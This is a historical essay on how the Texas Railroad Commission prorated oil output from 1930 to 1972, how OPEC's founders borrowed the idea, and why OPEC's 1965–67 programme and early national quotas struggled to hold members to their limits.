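# OPEC production quotas and the Texas model of limiting oil output

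## How Texas limited oil output, 1930–1972

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a group of oil-exporting states that try to support the price of oil by agreeing on a production limit, or quota, for each member. Five governments founded it in 1960. Since late 2016 OPEC has agreed limits together with Russia, Kazakhstan and other exporters, and the wider group is called OPEC+. A quota limits how much a member can sell, so each member would like to exceed its own quota while the others keep to theirs. An international limit on the computing power used to train AI models would face much the same problem.

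OPEC's founders had studied Texas's oil regulations and wanted to limit output across countries the way Texas limited it across wells. From the early 1930s to 1972, a state agency called the Railroad Commission of Texas set how much oil each well could produce. The legislature had created the Commission in 1891 to regulate railroads, then gave it authority over pipelines in 1917 and responsibility for preventing waste of oil and gas in 1919. Its three commissioners were elected politicians. Dividing a permitted total of output among wells or producers is called prorationing, and the amount that a Texas well or field could produce in a given period was called its allowable.

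### The rule of capture and the East Texas field

An oil well lowers the pressure around it, so oil flows towards it from other parts of the reservoir, including the parts under the neighbours' land. American courts dealt with this through the rule of capture, under which oil belongs to whoever brings it up on his own land. The Texas Supreme Court restated the rule in 1962, in a case summarized in the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*. The court said that the owner of the land to which the oil has flowed owns it, and owes nothing to the owner of the land it came from.

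A landowner who left oil in the ground to wait for a better price could lose it to a neighbour's well. His only defence was to drill his own well and pump at least as fast, and the neighbour had the same reason to hurry. Leases added to the pressure because an oil company that leased land usually had an implied duty to protect it from drainage, and could owe damages or forfeit the lease if it did not drill.

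Fast pumping also damaged the reservoir by using up the natural pressure that pushed the oil out and by drawing in water. Phenomenal World's *Hot Oil* (2020), an essay in favour of reviving prorationing, says that producers before prorationing were lucky to recover 10 percent of the oil in a reservoir, while experts in the 1980s thought 80 percent of the oil in East Texas was recoverable. This compares a rough general figure with an estimate for a single field, so it is a poor measure of how much oil the limits themselves saved.

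The East Texas field turned this into a national problem. In October 1930 a prospector named C. M. "Dad" Joiner struck oil on a farm in Rusk County. According to the Texas State Library's *The Oil Wars*, the field beneath was 43 miles long and five miles wide, the largest yet found, and at its peak it produced 37 percent of the oil in the United States and 22 percent of the world's. Thousands of small operators drilled it. Humble, one of the large companies, offered to build a pipeline and buy from everyone on equal terms if the operators would pool their land into 20-acre units, but they refused.

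Crude sold for $1.27 a barrel in 1929, Time reported. The first East Texas oil sold for $1.10, according to the East Texas Oil Museum, but the price soon fell to 15 cents. By the summer of 1931 it was 6 cents, against a production cost of about 80 cents, and the Texas State Library records a low of 2 cents. Some of the lowest prices may be for stolen oil, since another Texas State Library page lists a 1931 low of 10 cents, and 3 cents for oil siphoned from pipelines or other people's land. Operators kept pumping because much of the 80 cents had presumably already been spent on drilling, and oil left in the ground might come up through someone else's well. Some pumped more as the price fell, to recover what they could.

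### How the Commission got its authority

In August 1930, two months before Joiner's discovery, the Commission issued its first statewide limit, 750,000 barrels a day. The limit had a weak legal basis. The 1919 statute let the Commission prevent waste, but a 1929 amendment excluded "economic waste", meaning production that was harmful only because it depressed the price. East Texas operators argued that the Commission was using conservation as a pretext for fixing prices. A federal court agreed in July 1931, in *Macmillan v. Railroad Commission*, and struck down the East Texas order. The legislature then forbade the Commission outright to limit production to market demand.

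Within a year, opinion turned in favor of prorationing. In May 1932 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar system in Oklahoma. According to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1866-1939*, the Court reasoned that holding output to market demand prevents physical waste, since oil that nobody will buy has to go into storage, and that any effect on price is "merely incidental". In June, 90 percent of the East Texas operators signed a request to bring prorationing back. Carl Estes, the newspaper editor who had led the small producers against it, was by then writing that low prices and falling reservoir pressure were driving them out of business. In November the legislature passed the Market Demand Act, which authorized the Commission to determine the reasonable market demand for Texas oil and to divide production accordingly.

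### Setting the monthly allowable

Each month, oil executives testified at hearings, and the Commission estimated how much oil the market would take the next month. It then subtracted the supply it did not control, which came from other states and abroad. The remainder was the total for Texas.

A Texas statute of April 1931 exempted marginal wells from cuts. These were wells that could produce only a little: ten barrels a day for a well down to 2,000 feet, twenty down to 3,500 feet, and forty for anything deeper. The Commission subtracted the output of exempt wells from the Texas total and divided the rest among the other wells. Each of these had a full allowable based mainly on its depth. World Oil's *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities*, an industry commentary, explains the use of depth as a stand-in for the operator's costs. The Commission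 then let each of these wells produce the same percentage of its full allowable or, equivalently, produce at the full rate for a set number of days in the month.

Suppose buyers want 8 million barrels a day and other states and imports supply 5 million, so Texas may produce 3 million. Exempt wells produce 1 million of that, which leaves 2 million for the other wells. If those wells could produce 5 million at their full allowables, the factor is 2 divided by 5, or 40 percent, and each of them may run for 12 days in a 30-day month. One with a full allowable of 100 barrels a day may produce 1,200 barrels that month.

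If imports then rise by half a million barrels a day, the Texas total falls to 2.5 million. The exempt wells still produce their million, so the others get 1.5 million. Their factor drops to 30 percent, and their producing days to nine a month. A one-sixth cut in the state's output therefore cuts the non-exempt wells' output by one quarter.

"Market demand" in this procedure meant demand at the prevailing price. People will buy more oil at 50 cents than at a dollar, so the amount demanded depends on the price. The Commission kept the price where it was by estimating how much buyers would take at that price and allowing no more to be produced. The Supreme Court may have thought the effect on price incidental, but the producers who asked for the system back in 1932 had little doubt that it was meant to keep the price up.

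Dividing the total among wells was as contentious as setting it. In September 1931 the Commission allowed East Texas about 400,000 barrels a day and gave every well 225 barrels, whatever its acreage or potential. In February 1932 it allowed about 325,000 barrels and gave every well 75 barrels. These figures imply roughly 1,800 wells under the first order and 4,300 under the second, less than six months later. By the end of 1932 the field had 9,300 wells. Operators had other reasons to drill, but a flat amount per well encouraged drilling because a second well on the same plot doubled the amount the plot was allowed to produce. The Commission later took acreage, well potential and field pressure into account.

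The Texas Railroad Commission still favoured small producers, granting them generous exceptions to its rules on well spacing and allowables (production limits). The Texas State Library's *The Power Years* describes this as being in return for their support. Producers drilled thousands of marginal wells that added cost but little oil, and the extra cost later made it harder for Texas to compete with imports.

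### What made the limits stick

The Market Demand Act did not settle matters. Prices rose from 10 to 85 cents after it passed, then sank to 4 cents in May 1933 as some producers won new injunctions and others ignored their allowables. Oil produced above the legal limit was "hot oil", and a good deal of it left the state. Several things eventually made the limits hold:

- The courts stopped blocking the orders. Injunctions had stayed all 19 of the Commission's prorationing orders in 1932, but from 1936 Texas courts let an order stand if substantial evidence supported it, and in 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed federal judges to leave such disputes to the state courts.
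- Inspection improved. In 1931 the Commission had one engineer and no geologist, and some of its field inspectors took bribes; from September 1932 it required detailed reports on production and transport, and its staff, for all its duties, grew from 69 in 1930 to 566 in 1939.
- Troops closed the field in August 1931. Governor Ross Sterling, a former president of Humble, sent 1,100 National Guard soldiers after a meeting of 1,200 producers asked him for martial law, but a federal court ruled six months later that he could not take over the Commission's functions.
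- Congress banned the shipment of hot oil across state lines, first in 1933 and, after the Supreme Court struck that ban down, again in the Connally Hot Oil Act of February 1935. A federal board at Kilgore, in the middle of the field, then issued shipping permits and inspected wells jointly with the state, as the National Archives' *Records of the United States Geologic Survey* describes.
- From 1959 to 1973 the federal government limited imports. It set them equal to the gap between its estimates of domestic demand and domestic supply, according to Knowledge Problem's *Politicized Implementation of U.S. Oil Import Quotas, 1959-1973* (2013), so foreign oil could not simply fill the space that Texas left.

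The troops had the quickest effect. With soldiers in the field and the September 1931 order in force, crude rose from 2 cents to 85 cents almost overnight, according to the Texas State Library. Yet hot oil flowed even under martial law, and a year later the price was back near 30 cents. Lasting order came only around 1935, which suggests that the federal ban was responsible. A producer could hide a valve or bribe an inspector, but he still had to get the oil to a buyer, and most buyers were outside Texas. This inference rests on timing, though, and Texas law also changed in the same years. In 1934 the legislature made it a felony to break the rules on measuring and reporting oil, and in May 1935 it let the state confiscate and sell hot oil.

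The Connally Act left Texas to set its own production limits, while the federal government policed shipments of contraband oil out of the state. The U.S. Code (2006) defines contraband oil as oil produced, transported or withdrawn from storage in excess of what state law permits.

Some operators continued to evade the limits despite these measures. In 1962, after recurring rumours of violations, the Commission began to order surveys of East Texas wells to find out whether operators had slanted them under other people's leases. It also tried to penalise offenders by refusing to let straightened wells produce until the allowables they had forgone equalled the oil they had taken. The Texas Supreme Court rejected that penalty in 1964.

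### Why each member gains by overproducing

The rule of capture explains why producers who share a reservoir race to pump its oil. An output agreement has a second weakness, which would remain even if every producer had its own reservoir.

In a simple example, five equal producers each have a cost of $10 a barrel, and the price in dollars is 110 minus their total output in millions of barrels a day. If each produces 10 million barrels a day, the total is 50 million and the price is $60. Each producer makes a profit of $50 a barrel, or $500 million a day. This total output gives the group its highest possible combined profit.

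One of them now produces 12 million while the rest stay at 10 million. Total output is 52 million, the price falls to $58, and the margin is $48. The overproducer earns 12 million times $48, or $576 million, while each of the others earns $480 million.

| Output (million barrels a day) | Price | Overproducer earns ($ million a day) | Each producer at 10 million earns ($ million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
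| All five produce 10 | $60 | none overproduces | 500 |
| One produces 12, four produce 10 | $58 | 576 | 480 |
| Four produce 12, one produces 10 | $52 | 504 | 420 |
| All five produce 12 | $50 | 480 | none at 10 million |

The overproducer gains because it bears only part of the damage. Its 2 million extra barrels bring in $96 million, while the $2 fall in price costs it $20 million on the 10 million barrels it was already selling, leaving it $76 million ahead. The same fall costs the other four producers a combined $80 million.

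Suppose the other four are already producing 12 million barrels a day each. The fifth earns $420 million if it keeps its promise and $480 million if it joins them. Overproducing earns it more whether or not the others comply. When all five overproduce, each earns $480 million, less than the $500 million they had at the start. With these numbers, each producer can still gain by raising its own output until all five are at about 16.7 million barrels a day, where the price is under $17 and each earns about $278 million.

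In East Texas the temptation to pump more was even stronger, because there were thousands of operators and none could noticeably lower the price alone. An operator who pumped extra barrels kept nearly all the gain and passed nearly all the loss on to the others.

To deter the overproducer in the example, a penalty must cost it more than $76 million a day on average, after allowing for the chance that it isn't caught. Texas could impose penalties because it had courts, inspectors and the power to seize oil, and its laws applied to producers whether or not they had agreed to the limits.

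### Spare capacity and the swing producer

Prorationing gave Texas a great deal of spare capacity, which is output that a producer holds back but could bring on quickly. In the 1960s the Commission at times let wells run for only eight or nine days a month. According to a book review in the Texas Observer (1982), output averaged about 15 barrels a day per well, although many wells could have produced hundreds or even thousands.

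The owners of those wells paid for the idle capacity, and the country drew on it in emergencies. During the Second World War the oil-producing states pumped at their maximum, and Texas supplied 80 percent of the increase, according to the Texas State Library. In July 1967, after war in the Middle East disrupted supplies, the Commission held an emergency conference with company executives and raised the state's allowable to a record 3,166,000 barrels a day.

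A swing producer uses such capacity to balance the market for a whole group, cutting its own output when there is too much oil and raising it when there is too little. This is expensive for the swing producer. In the earlier example of five producers, one is producing 12 million barrels a day. If another cuts to 8 million, the total returns to 50 million and the price to $60. The overproducer then earns $600 million and the other three earn $500 million each, while the swing producer earns $400 million instead of the $480 million it would have earned without cutting.

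Ernest Thompson, who sat on the Commission from 1932 or 1933 until 1965, said in 1935 that Texas had "absolute dominant control" of the world oil price. But he was a tireless promoter of the agency, and in the Texas State Library's view its fame exceeded its influence. Texas supplied 35 to 45 percent of the nation's oil until the 1970s, so its allowable mattered a great deal. However, Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization*, found that the state could adjust its output to hold the price only within a limited range. The Commission depended on the votes of small producers, so it could not make them absorb every surplus. Political pressure shaped the allowables of individual firms in favor of high-cost producers, which reduced the profits of the producing states as a group.

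In the late 1950s, Time reported, the Commission cut the state's producing days from eleven a month to nine, the lowest rate it had ever set, which took more than 500,000 barrels a day off the market. The independent producers had asked for the cut and blamed foreign oil for the surplus. After an earlier record cut, to 13 days, their associations had telegraphed Washington to complain that imports were replacing domestic oil. Without the import controls of 1959, Texas would have had to keep cutting output to make room for oil from every new field abroad.

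### March 1972

By the early 1970s the surplus was gone. Demand had grown throughout the postwar boom while output from the older fields declined, and the Commission had been raising allowables to keep up. On March 16, 1972, it set the factor for April at 100 percent. Two weeks later it excluded the East Texas field from the increase pending study, but nearly every other well in the state could now produce its full allowable. The Commission has never returned to serious prorationing of oil. It cut the factor to 99 percent in November 1976, mainly to make a point to the federal government about energy policy, and in 2020 it dismissed two producers' request to limit output again (Sigler and Shelton 2020, *Impressions from the TRRC's Historic Decision Against Prorationing*).

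The Texas Observer (2008) traces the end of American dominance of the oil business to that March meeting. The decline had taken years, but the date marks a change in what the Commission could do. Until then it could respond to a shortage by allowing more production days per month, as it had in 1967, and buyers knew this. At 100 percent it had no more days to add. It could still have ordered a cut, but the country now needed all the oil Texas could produce, and refiners would have replaced the missing barrels with imports. From April 1972 the price of oil depended on producers outside Texas that still had spare capacity.

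## How OPEC's founders took up the Texas model, 1948–1967

By 1972 some oil exporters outside Texas had already tried once to manage their output together. The idea came mainly from Juan Pablo Pérez Alfonzo, who directed Venezuela's oil policy from 1945 to 1948 and again from 1959 to 1963, and Abdullah Tariki, who directed Saudi Arabia's from 1954 to 1962. Both had lived in the United States while the Railroad Commission was limiting output in Texas. How much either man learned from the Commission is harder to establish than popular accounts of OPEC suggest.

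### What Pérez Alfonzo and Tariki knew of the Commission

A military coup drove Pérez Alfonzo out of Venezuela in 1948, and he spent ten years in exile, first in the United States and then in Mexico. According to an article the petroleum geologists' association AAPG (2020) published for OPEC's sixtieth anniversary, he was impressed by how the Commission allotted production to keep prices stable, and this led him to plan a similar global body. The Venezuelan playwright Ibsen Martinez writes in *OPEC* that Pérez Alfonzo "thoroughly studied" the Commission's methods and came to admire Clarence Gilmore, one of its commissioners.

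Neither account cites a letter, diary or speech as evidence. Martinez also dates the methods to the 1920s, before the Commission had issued any statewide limit. He takes his description of the Commission from historian William R. Childs's article about that decade, *Origins of the Texas Railroad Commission's Power to Control Production of Petroleum* (2011), and the date may come from there too. *Relaciones petroleras entre Estados Unidos y Venezuela* (Tarre de Lara, 1988) quotes a biographer who says Pérez Alfonzo spent his exile reading oil economics in American and Mexican libraries, but who does not mention Texas.

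Pérez Alfonzo's actions after he returned to office are better evidence. By August 1959 Venezuela had a Coordinating Commission for the Conservation and Commerce of Hydrocarbons, which he called the instrument for defending prices. Tarre de Lara explains that the commission tried to match Venezuela's output to demand and could forbid a company to export oil at an excessive discount. It closely resembled the Texas body, which also matched production to demand in the name of conservation. The resemblance doesn't prove that he copied Texas, but he had lived in the United States, where such bodies were normal.

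Tariki had a master's degree in petroleum engineering from the University of Texas, Time reported in 1959. It is doubtful that he also trained at the Commission. AAPG says he did an internship there before working for Texaco. But a biography published by Jadaliyya lists an internship with Texaco in California, and the biographical note to a speech by al-Tariqi (1965), another spelling of his name, mentions a year's training in the American oil industry without naming an employer. AAPG is unreliable on such details, since it also says Tariki got to know Pérez Alfonzo on visits to Venezuela in 1951 and 1956, when by its own account Pérez Alfonzo was in exile.

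The Commission had its offices in Austin, so a student of oil there in the 1940s would almost certainly have heard about prorationing, even without an internship. Tariki told Time that his best friends were still in Texas and that he sent all his assistants to the university there.

Texas Co-op Power's *Texas’ OPEC*, an article in a magazine for members of electric cooperatives, goes further, claiming that a "proto-OPEC" hired the Commission's chief engineer to explain the system. The article gives no name, date or document, and it quotes David Prindle, who wrote a book about the Commission, only on other points. OPEC was not founded until September 1960, so before then there was no organization that could have hired him. If a Texan engineer did advise someone, the most likely client was the Venezuelan government, which was already setting up its own controls. The American advisers who can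 be named are Frank Hendryx, a lawyer on Tariki's staff, and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which studied oil prices and profits before OPEC's first production programme. Vafai's *Production Control in the Petroleum Industry* (1971) notes that the firm's study was never released, though one oil economist believed it had found "serious obstacles to international prorationing".

So the claim about the engineer remains unconfirmed, and the case for a Texan education rests on circumstances for both men.

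### The Venezuelan version and its critics

Martinez argues against the story taught in Venezuelan schools, in which Pérez Alfonzo is the father of OPEC and takes on the industrial powers single-handed. He thinks the story is partly true, but that anti-American bias and Marxist ideas about imperialism lead it to play down or hide the American source. He is careless with dates, putting the Cairo meeting in 1960 instead of 1959 and OPEC's founding in August instead of September. Tarre de Lara gives a more careful Venezuelan account, in which Pérez Alfonzo's programme grew out of the policies he had begun in 1945, matured during his exile, and led logically to OPEC because Venezuela could not defend the price alone.

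Juan Carlos Boué, in *Opec at (More Than) Fifty*, rejects the official Venezuelan version for a different reason. He credits Manuel Egaña, an earlier minister whom the official history left out because he had served under a military government. In 1949 world oil output fell by 1.5 percent and Venezuela's by 1.6 percent, while the Middle East's rose by 14.8 percent. Middle Eastern oil cost far less to produce, and a visiting American banker advised Venezuela to lower its taxes to compete. Egaña wanted Middle Eastern governments to raise theirs instead. He had Venezuela's oil laws translated into English and Arabic, sent a mission to the region, and invited its governments to a congress in Caracas. Tariki attended in 1951, with instructions to study Venezuela's oil industry and oil law.

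Boué and Martinez are explaining different parts of OPEC. Egaña wanted the exporters to tax the companies equally, which requires no limit on anybody's output. The limit was Pérez Alfonzo's addition, and Texas is relevant mainly to that. (American practice had influenced the taxes as well: American experts helped to draft Venezuela's oil law of 1943, which aimed to match the best terms available on public land in the United States.)

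Venezuela had an obvious interest in dividing the market into shares among the exporters. Its oil cost more to produce than the Persian Gulf's, so it stood to lose sales in open competition, and an agreed share would protect it. Small Texas producers had wanted prorationing for much the same reason. The low-cost Gulf producers had less to gain, since without such an agreement they could expect to grow at Venezuela's expense.

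### From the price cuts to Baghdad

In the 1950s a few large Western companies produced and sold the exporting countries' oil under long concessions, and paid the governments royalties and taxes. In the Middle East these payments generally came to half the profit, which the companies calculated from a "posted" price that they announced themselves. When they cut the posted price by 18 cents, the governments lost about 9 cents on every barrel.

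BP led a price cut of that size in February 1959, which AAPG says left Saudi light crude at $1.90 a barrel. Tariki complained to Time that his country had lost $34 million and that nobody had consulted it. At 9 cents a barrel, $34 million works out to about a million barrels a day for a year, close to what Saudi Arabia then produced.

Venezuela's price fell as well, and in March the United States, which bought 40 percent of Venezuela's exports, imposed the import quotas that protected Texas. Venezuela's government first sought an agreement on production and prices within the Americas, according to a study that Tarre de Lara cites. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram from the Acting Secretary of State*, sent to London in April 1959, supports this. In it, the department asked the embassy to find Pérez Alfonzo on his way home and warn him that Washington was about to exempt oil arriving by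 pipeline from the quotas, ahead of any agreement with Venezuela on a "broader hemisphere approach". No such agreement followed, and Tarre de Lara suspects that Pérez Alfonzo later played down the attempt for that reason.

He had gone to Cairo for the first Arab Petroleum Congress, which Venezuela attended as an observer. Time reported that the Venezuelans were urging the Arabs "to join in limiting production to stabilize prices". This report is good contemporary evidence that he was proposing output limits abroad before OPEC existed. The same article discussed Tariki's years in Texas at length, but did not connect the proposal with the Railroad Commission.

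During the congress, Pérez Alfonzo and Tariki held a secret dinner at a yacht club in the suburb of Maadi with participants from Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq. Pérez Alfonzo proposed a gentlemen's agreement that each man would take back to his government. It called for a committee through which the exporters would consult one another about their oil interests, but it set no production limits. The Iranian and Iraqi signatories had no official standing at the congress, so their signatures did not bind their governments. The trade press heard about the informal talks and concluded that they had produced nothing.

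Boué says that Egaña officially introduced the two ministers when the congress began. Boué cites the Iranian signatory to dispute the popular story that the American journalist Wanda Jablonski brought them together in her hotel suite.

Then the companies cut prices again. On August 9, 1960, Esso took 10 to 14 cents off its Middle Eastern crudes, and the others followed, returning Saudi light to its 1949 price of $1.80. Pérez Alfonzo and Tariki telegraphed each other within hours. From September 10 to 14, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela met in Baghdad and founded OPEC. Together they accounted for 38 percent of the world's oil production and 90 percent of its exports.

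Most of what they resolved concerned prices. The companies were to keep prices steady, and the members would try to restore them to their level before the cuts. On output, the members promised only to "study and formulate a system" for stabilizing prices "by, among other means, the regulation of production", as quoted in The National's *A decision that set a new international order in motion*.

The American embassy in Baghdad reported on the conference the next day. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Iraq to the Department of State* (1960), the delegates had made no public reference to "proposals for joint prorationing". The embassy evidently knew of such proposals and used the American term for them. But the term was common throughout the oil industry, so the telegram does not show that anyone at the conference had mentioned Texas. An October 1960 trade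 press article, reprinted in Petroleum Economist's *From the Archives* (2024), described OPEC as a means of consulting together and stabilizing crude prices.

### The production programme of 1965–67

OPEC did little about output for more than four years. Vafai says this was because the members' production policies differed too much and a royalty dispute with the companies took up their attention. They settled most of that dispute in November 1964. By then both original advocates had left office. Tariki lost his post in 1962 after backing the losing side in a struggle within the Saudi royal family, and Pérez Alfonzo stepped down in 1963. Venezuela still wanted a common limit, and producers were still offering more oil than buyers would take at the posted price.

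OPEC called a special conference in Geneva in April 1965. NYU Libraries' *Minutes of OPEC meetings*, a catalogue with summaries of the minutes, records that the delegates debated surplus production and how to divide output among members, then approved a programme. In Tripoli in July, they resolved to adopt it as "a transitory measure".

The programme shared out only the growth in output and left existing output alone. OPEC took a base year, estimated how much more oil its customers would want over the following twelve months, and allotted part of the increase to each member. A country's limit was its output in the base year plus its allotment. During the last three months of the period, the governments were to tell the companies on their territory not to exceed the limit. OPEC denied that it was trying to control its members' total production.

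Vafai's figures for the first six months, which compare the second half of 1965 with the second half of 1964, show how the plan worked out:

| Country | Extra output allotted for 1965–66 (barrels a day) | Planned growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 304,000 | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Saudi Arabia | 254,000 | 12% | 5.9% |
| Libya | 210,000 | 20% | 30% |
| Kuwait | 147,000 | 6.5% | −0.8% |
| Iraq | 125,000 | 10% | 3.7% |
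| Venezuela | 115,000 | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Qatar | 67,000 | 32% | 1.6% |
| Indonesia | 48,000 | 10% | −2.5% |
| All OPEC | 1,270,000 | 10% | 6.1% |

Seven of the eight members stayed within their limits, but this is weak evidence that they held back output to comply. OPEC had allowed for growth of 10 percent and buyers took only about 6 percent more, so most members could sell all the oil the companies wanted to lift and still fall short of their targets. OPEC never explained how it chose the targets. According to a trade journal that Vafai cites, it took most of them from the companies' production forecasts. For the second year, OPEC raised the total allotment slightly, to 1,289,000 barrels a day.

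Libya was the exception. It produced 23.3 million tons in the second half of 1964, so its limit of 20 percent growth allowed it 28 million. It produced 30.3 million, more than 90,000 barrels a day over the limit, and accounted for more than a third of OPEC's total increase.

If OPEC had responded to weak demand as the Railroad Commission did, by cutting every growth allotment by the same factor, each allotment would have shrunk to about 61 percent of its planned size. Libya could then have increased its output by 12 percent and Iran by 11 percent, but both countries' output actually grew much faster. A plan that followed demand would have brought OPEC into conflict with Iran as well as Libya.

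### Why the programme failed

Libya never accepted its limit. OPEC's conference decisions had to be unanimous, but the July resolution only submitted the programme to the member governments for approval, so a country could let it pass at the conference and reject it at home. The conference had met in Libya's capital, and the Libyan oil minister, Fuad al-Kabazi, had addressed it, but by the end of August he was telling the trade press that "there is no production limit, none imposed, and we never accepted one".

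His reason was understandable, since Libya was a new producer with large reserves, and a percentage increase on a small base would have kept it small. The independent companies operating there were also cutting prices to win customers. Texas gave newly discovered fields special allowables, exempt from the monthly cuts, and made older wells absorb the reductions. OPEC went some way in this direction by allowing Libya twice the average growth. Vafai thought that a working programme would have to give newcomers a disproportionate share of the growing market, which means that established producers must agree to take less.

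The other governments did not run their oil fields. The large international companies produced about 84 percent of the oil in OPEC countries. Saudi Arabia's output came from Aramco, which belonged to four American companies. Texaco, Standard Oil of California and Standard Oil of New Jersey each held 30 percent, and Mobil held 10 percent. The owners decided among themselves how much oil to take, based on what their refineries and customers needed. They also spread production over several countries, because they had learned from Iran's nationalization of its oil in 1951 not to depend on one government. A Saudi minister might limit Aramco's production, but he could not make its owners take more oil than they wanted.

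This mattered because several members wanted to produce more. In April 1966 OPEC's conference accused the companies of manipulating production in countries whose output had grown too slowly, and promised those countries its support if matters did not improve that year. The programme had begun nine months earlier as a way to restrain a surplus, but OPEC was now protesting that some of its members produced too little.

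The companies' control is only part of the explanation, since a determined government could cut output. In the summer of 1970 Libya ordered Occidental, an American company, to reduce production from 800,000 barrels a day to 485,000, saying that the higher rate was damaging the fields, which Occidental denied. By the autumn Occidental had agreed to a price increase worth $70 million, its production was nearly back to the old level, and the government had stopped mentioning damage.

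Libya could do that in 1970 because the surplus was disappearing. In 1965 the companies could have replaced any oil a government held back with oil from a neighbouring country, so a government that cut output alone would have lost revenue without raising the price. The governments could also increase their income more safely by bargaining for a larger share of the profit, and they did so without holding back any oil. Boué calls the 1960s arguably OPEC's finest hour because its members' revenue rose considerably while prices were falling.

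The members also had conflicting aims. Venezuela had limited its own production before OPEC existed, while Iran wanted as much output as possible. When war closed the Suez Canal in June 1967, the Arab members in the Middle East reduced their exports, and Iran and Venezuela produced more. Vafai treats their increases as a breach of "cartel ethics". That seems harsh, because neither country had promised to join an Arab embargo. But the episode shows that Venezuela, which had argued longest for restraint, would use its spare capacity when others cut back.

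Oil from outside OPEC was another difficulty. By December 1965 the delegates were discussing how growing output in Abu Dhabi and Nigeria would affect the programme. OPEC responded by recruiting such countries. Abu Dhabi joined in 1967, but each new member posed the same problem as Libya, because it started with low output and wanted to produce more.

OPEC's Economic Commission kept reporting on a joint programme for the rest of the decade. In December 1970, at Caracas, the conference set up a committee to prepare a "definite and realistic" one to start in 1972. Two months later, in Tehran, six Persian Gulf producers signed an agreement with the oil companies that raised posted prices by 33 cents and scheduled regular increases until 1975. Vafai asked whether the agreement had removed the reason for limiting output. OPEC's members did not adopt national quotas until 1982.

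### What the exporters copied from Texas

The most open borrowing from Texas came from the Arab Petroleum Congress, an Arab League conference that several OPEC members attended. A paper for its sixth meeting, held in Baghdad in March 1967, called international prorationing "a deduction from the procedure of the Texas Railroad Commission" and of other American agencies. The paper names the Commission as the model, but it dates from seven years after OPEC's founding and does not show what Pérez Alfonzo had read in Washington.

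The paper proposed that an international office, like the U.S. Bureau of Mines, should estimate world demand. The exporters would share out that total, and each government would divide its quota among its own fields and wells. Under a worldwide "Hot Oil" law, consuming countries would refuse any cargo that exceeded the exporter's quota.

Congress had banned hot oil within the United States partly to protect American producers. The proposal left enforcement to importing countries, which had little reason to carry it out. They had no producers to protect in Libya or Iran, and they would have been helping foreign governments raise the price of the fuel they imported.

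The exporters also adopted the language of conservation. OPEC's resolutions described oil as a wasting asset, and speakers at the Arab congresses presented prorationing as a cure for waste. Vafai, who considered prorationing wasteful even in Texas, argued that the reasoning made still less sense abroad. In most OPEC countries the state owned the whole reservoir, so neighbours were not racing to pump the same oil. A few fields crossed a border, such as those between Saudi Arabia and Iran, but there the two governments could agree on rules for drilling.

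Vafai's argument refutes the shared-reservoir case for limiting output, but Pérez Alfonzo had another one. He believed that oil was worth more than its market price and that countries should save it for future generations. An owner who expects oil to become scarcer may sensibly leave some in the ground even if nobody else shares his reservoir, though he may not need an international quota to do so.

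The exporters were more open about prices than the Texans. Ernest Thompson of the Railroad Commission, who had once boasted of Texas's control over the world price, told a congressional committee in 1957, "I know nothing about price." OPEC said openly in 1965 that it wanted to stop prices from eroding. In 1968 it issued a model regulation on conservation that contained no production limits, whereas Texas had always combined the two. By 1971 only Venezuela had fully adopted the regulation.

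OPEC did not copy the inspectors, courts and shipping ban that had made Texas producers obey the limits, so it could not inspect fields, fine companies or seize cargoes. Its secretariat and Economic Commission collected information, but in 1965 its members were still struggling to get price data from the companies in Qatar.

Boué writes that OPEC is no more a cartel than the Railroad Commission was. The comparison is fair when it comes to their aims, since both divided a market to support a price, but OPEC had less power to enforce its limits. An East Texas operator could not opt out of the limit the Commission set on his output, but when Libya rejected its OPEC limit in 1965, the other members could only try to persuade it.

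In the 1970s the exporting governments took over the concessions, which gave them the control over production that most of them had lacked in 1965 and also made them the producers. The Texas commissioners regulated wells that belonged to other people, but an OPEC oil minister who had to hold his country to its quota now worked for the government that earned the money from exceeding it.

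## The first national quotas and the price collapse, 1982–1990

The exporting governments took over their oil in stages. Algeria nationalized 51 percent of the French concessions in 1971, Iraq took over its main concession in 1972, Saudi Arabia raised its share of Aramco to 60 percent in 1974, and Venezuela nationalized its industry on January 1, 1976. They gained control of prices sooner, and in December 1973 the Gulf members more than doubled the posted price, to $11.65 a barrel.

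For the rest of the decade OPEC's members agreed on prices and left output to each government. This worked as long as buyers wanted most of the oil on offer. Then the price doubled again after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and buyers cut back. World oil demand fell by about 10 percent between 1979 and 1983 (Gately 1986, *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*), while Mexico, the North Sea and many small producers pumped more. Because OPEC supplied whatever the rest of the world did not, both changes reduced demand for its oil, which fell by nearly 40 percent between 1979 and 1982.

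### The quotas of 1982 and 1983

In early 1982 OPEC's official price for its benchmark, a light Saudi crude, was $34 a barrel. The members could hold that price only by selling less, so they had to agree on how much less each would sell. They adopted the first national quotas at an extraordinary conference on March 19 and 20.

The table shows these quotas and the next two sets, in thousands of barrels a day, from OPEC's *Annual Statistical Bulletin 2020*. It omits Indonesia, Qatar and Ecuador, which were no longer members in 2020. The last column comes from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018).

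| Country | Quota from April 1982 | Quota from April 1983 | Quota from November 1984 | Average output in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 7,150 | none (5,000 implied) | 4,353 | 3,388 |
| Iran | 1,200 | 2,400 | 2,300 | 2,250 |
| Venezuela | 1,500 | 1,675 | 1,555 | 1,677 |
| Nigeria | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,495 |
| Iraq | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,433 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,000 | 1,100 | 950 | 1,193 |
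| Libya | 750 | 1,100 | 990 | 1,059 |
| Kuwait | 800 | 1,050 | 900 | 1,023 |
| Algeria | 650 | 725 | 663 | 1,036 |
| Gabon | 150 | 150 | 137 | 172 |

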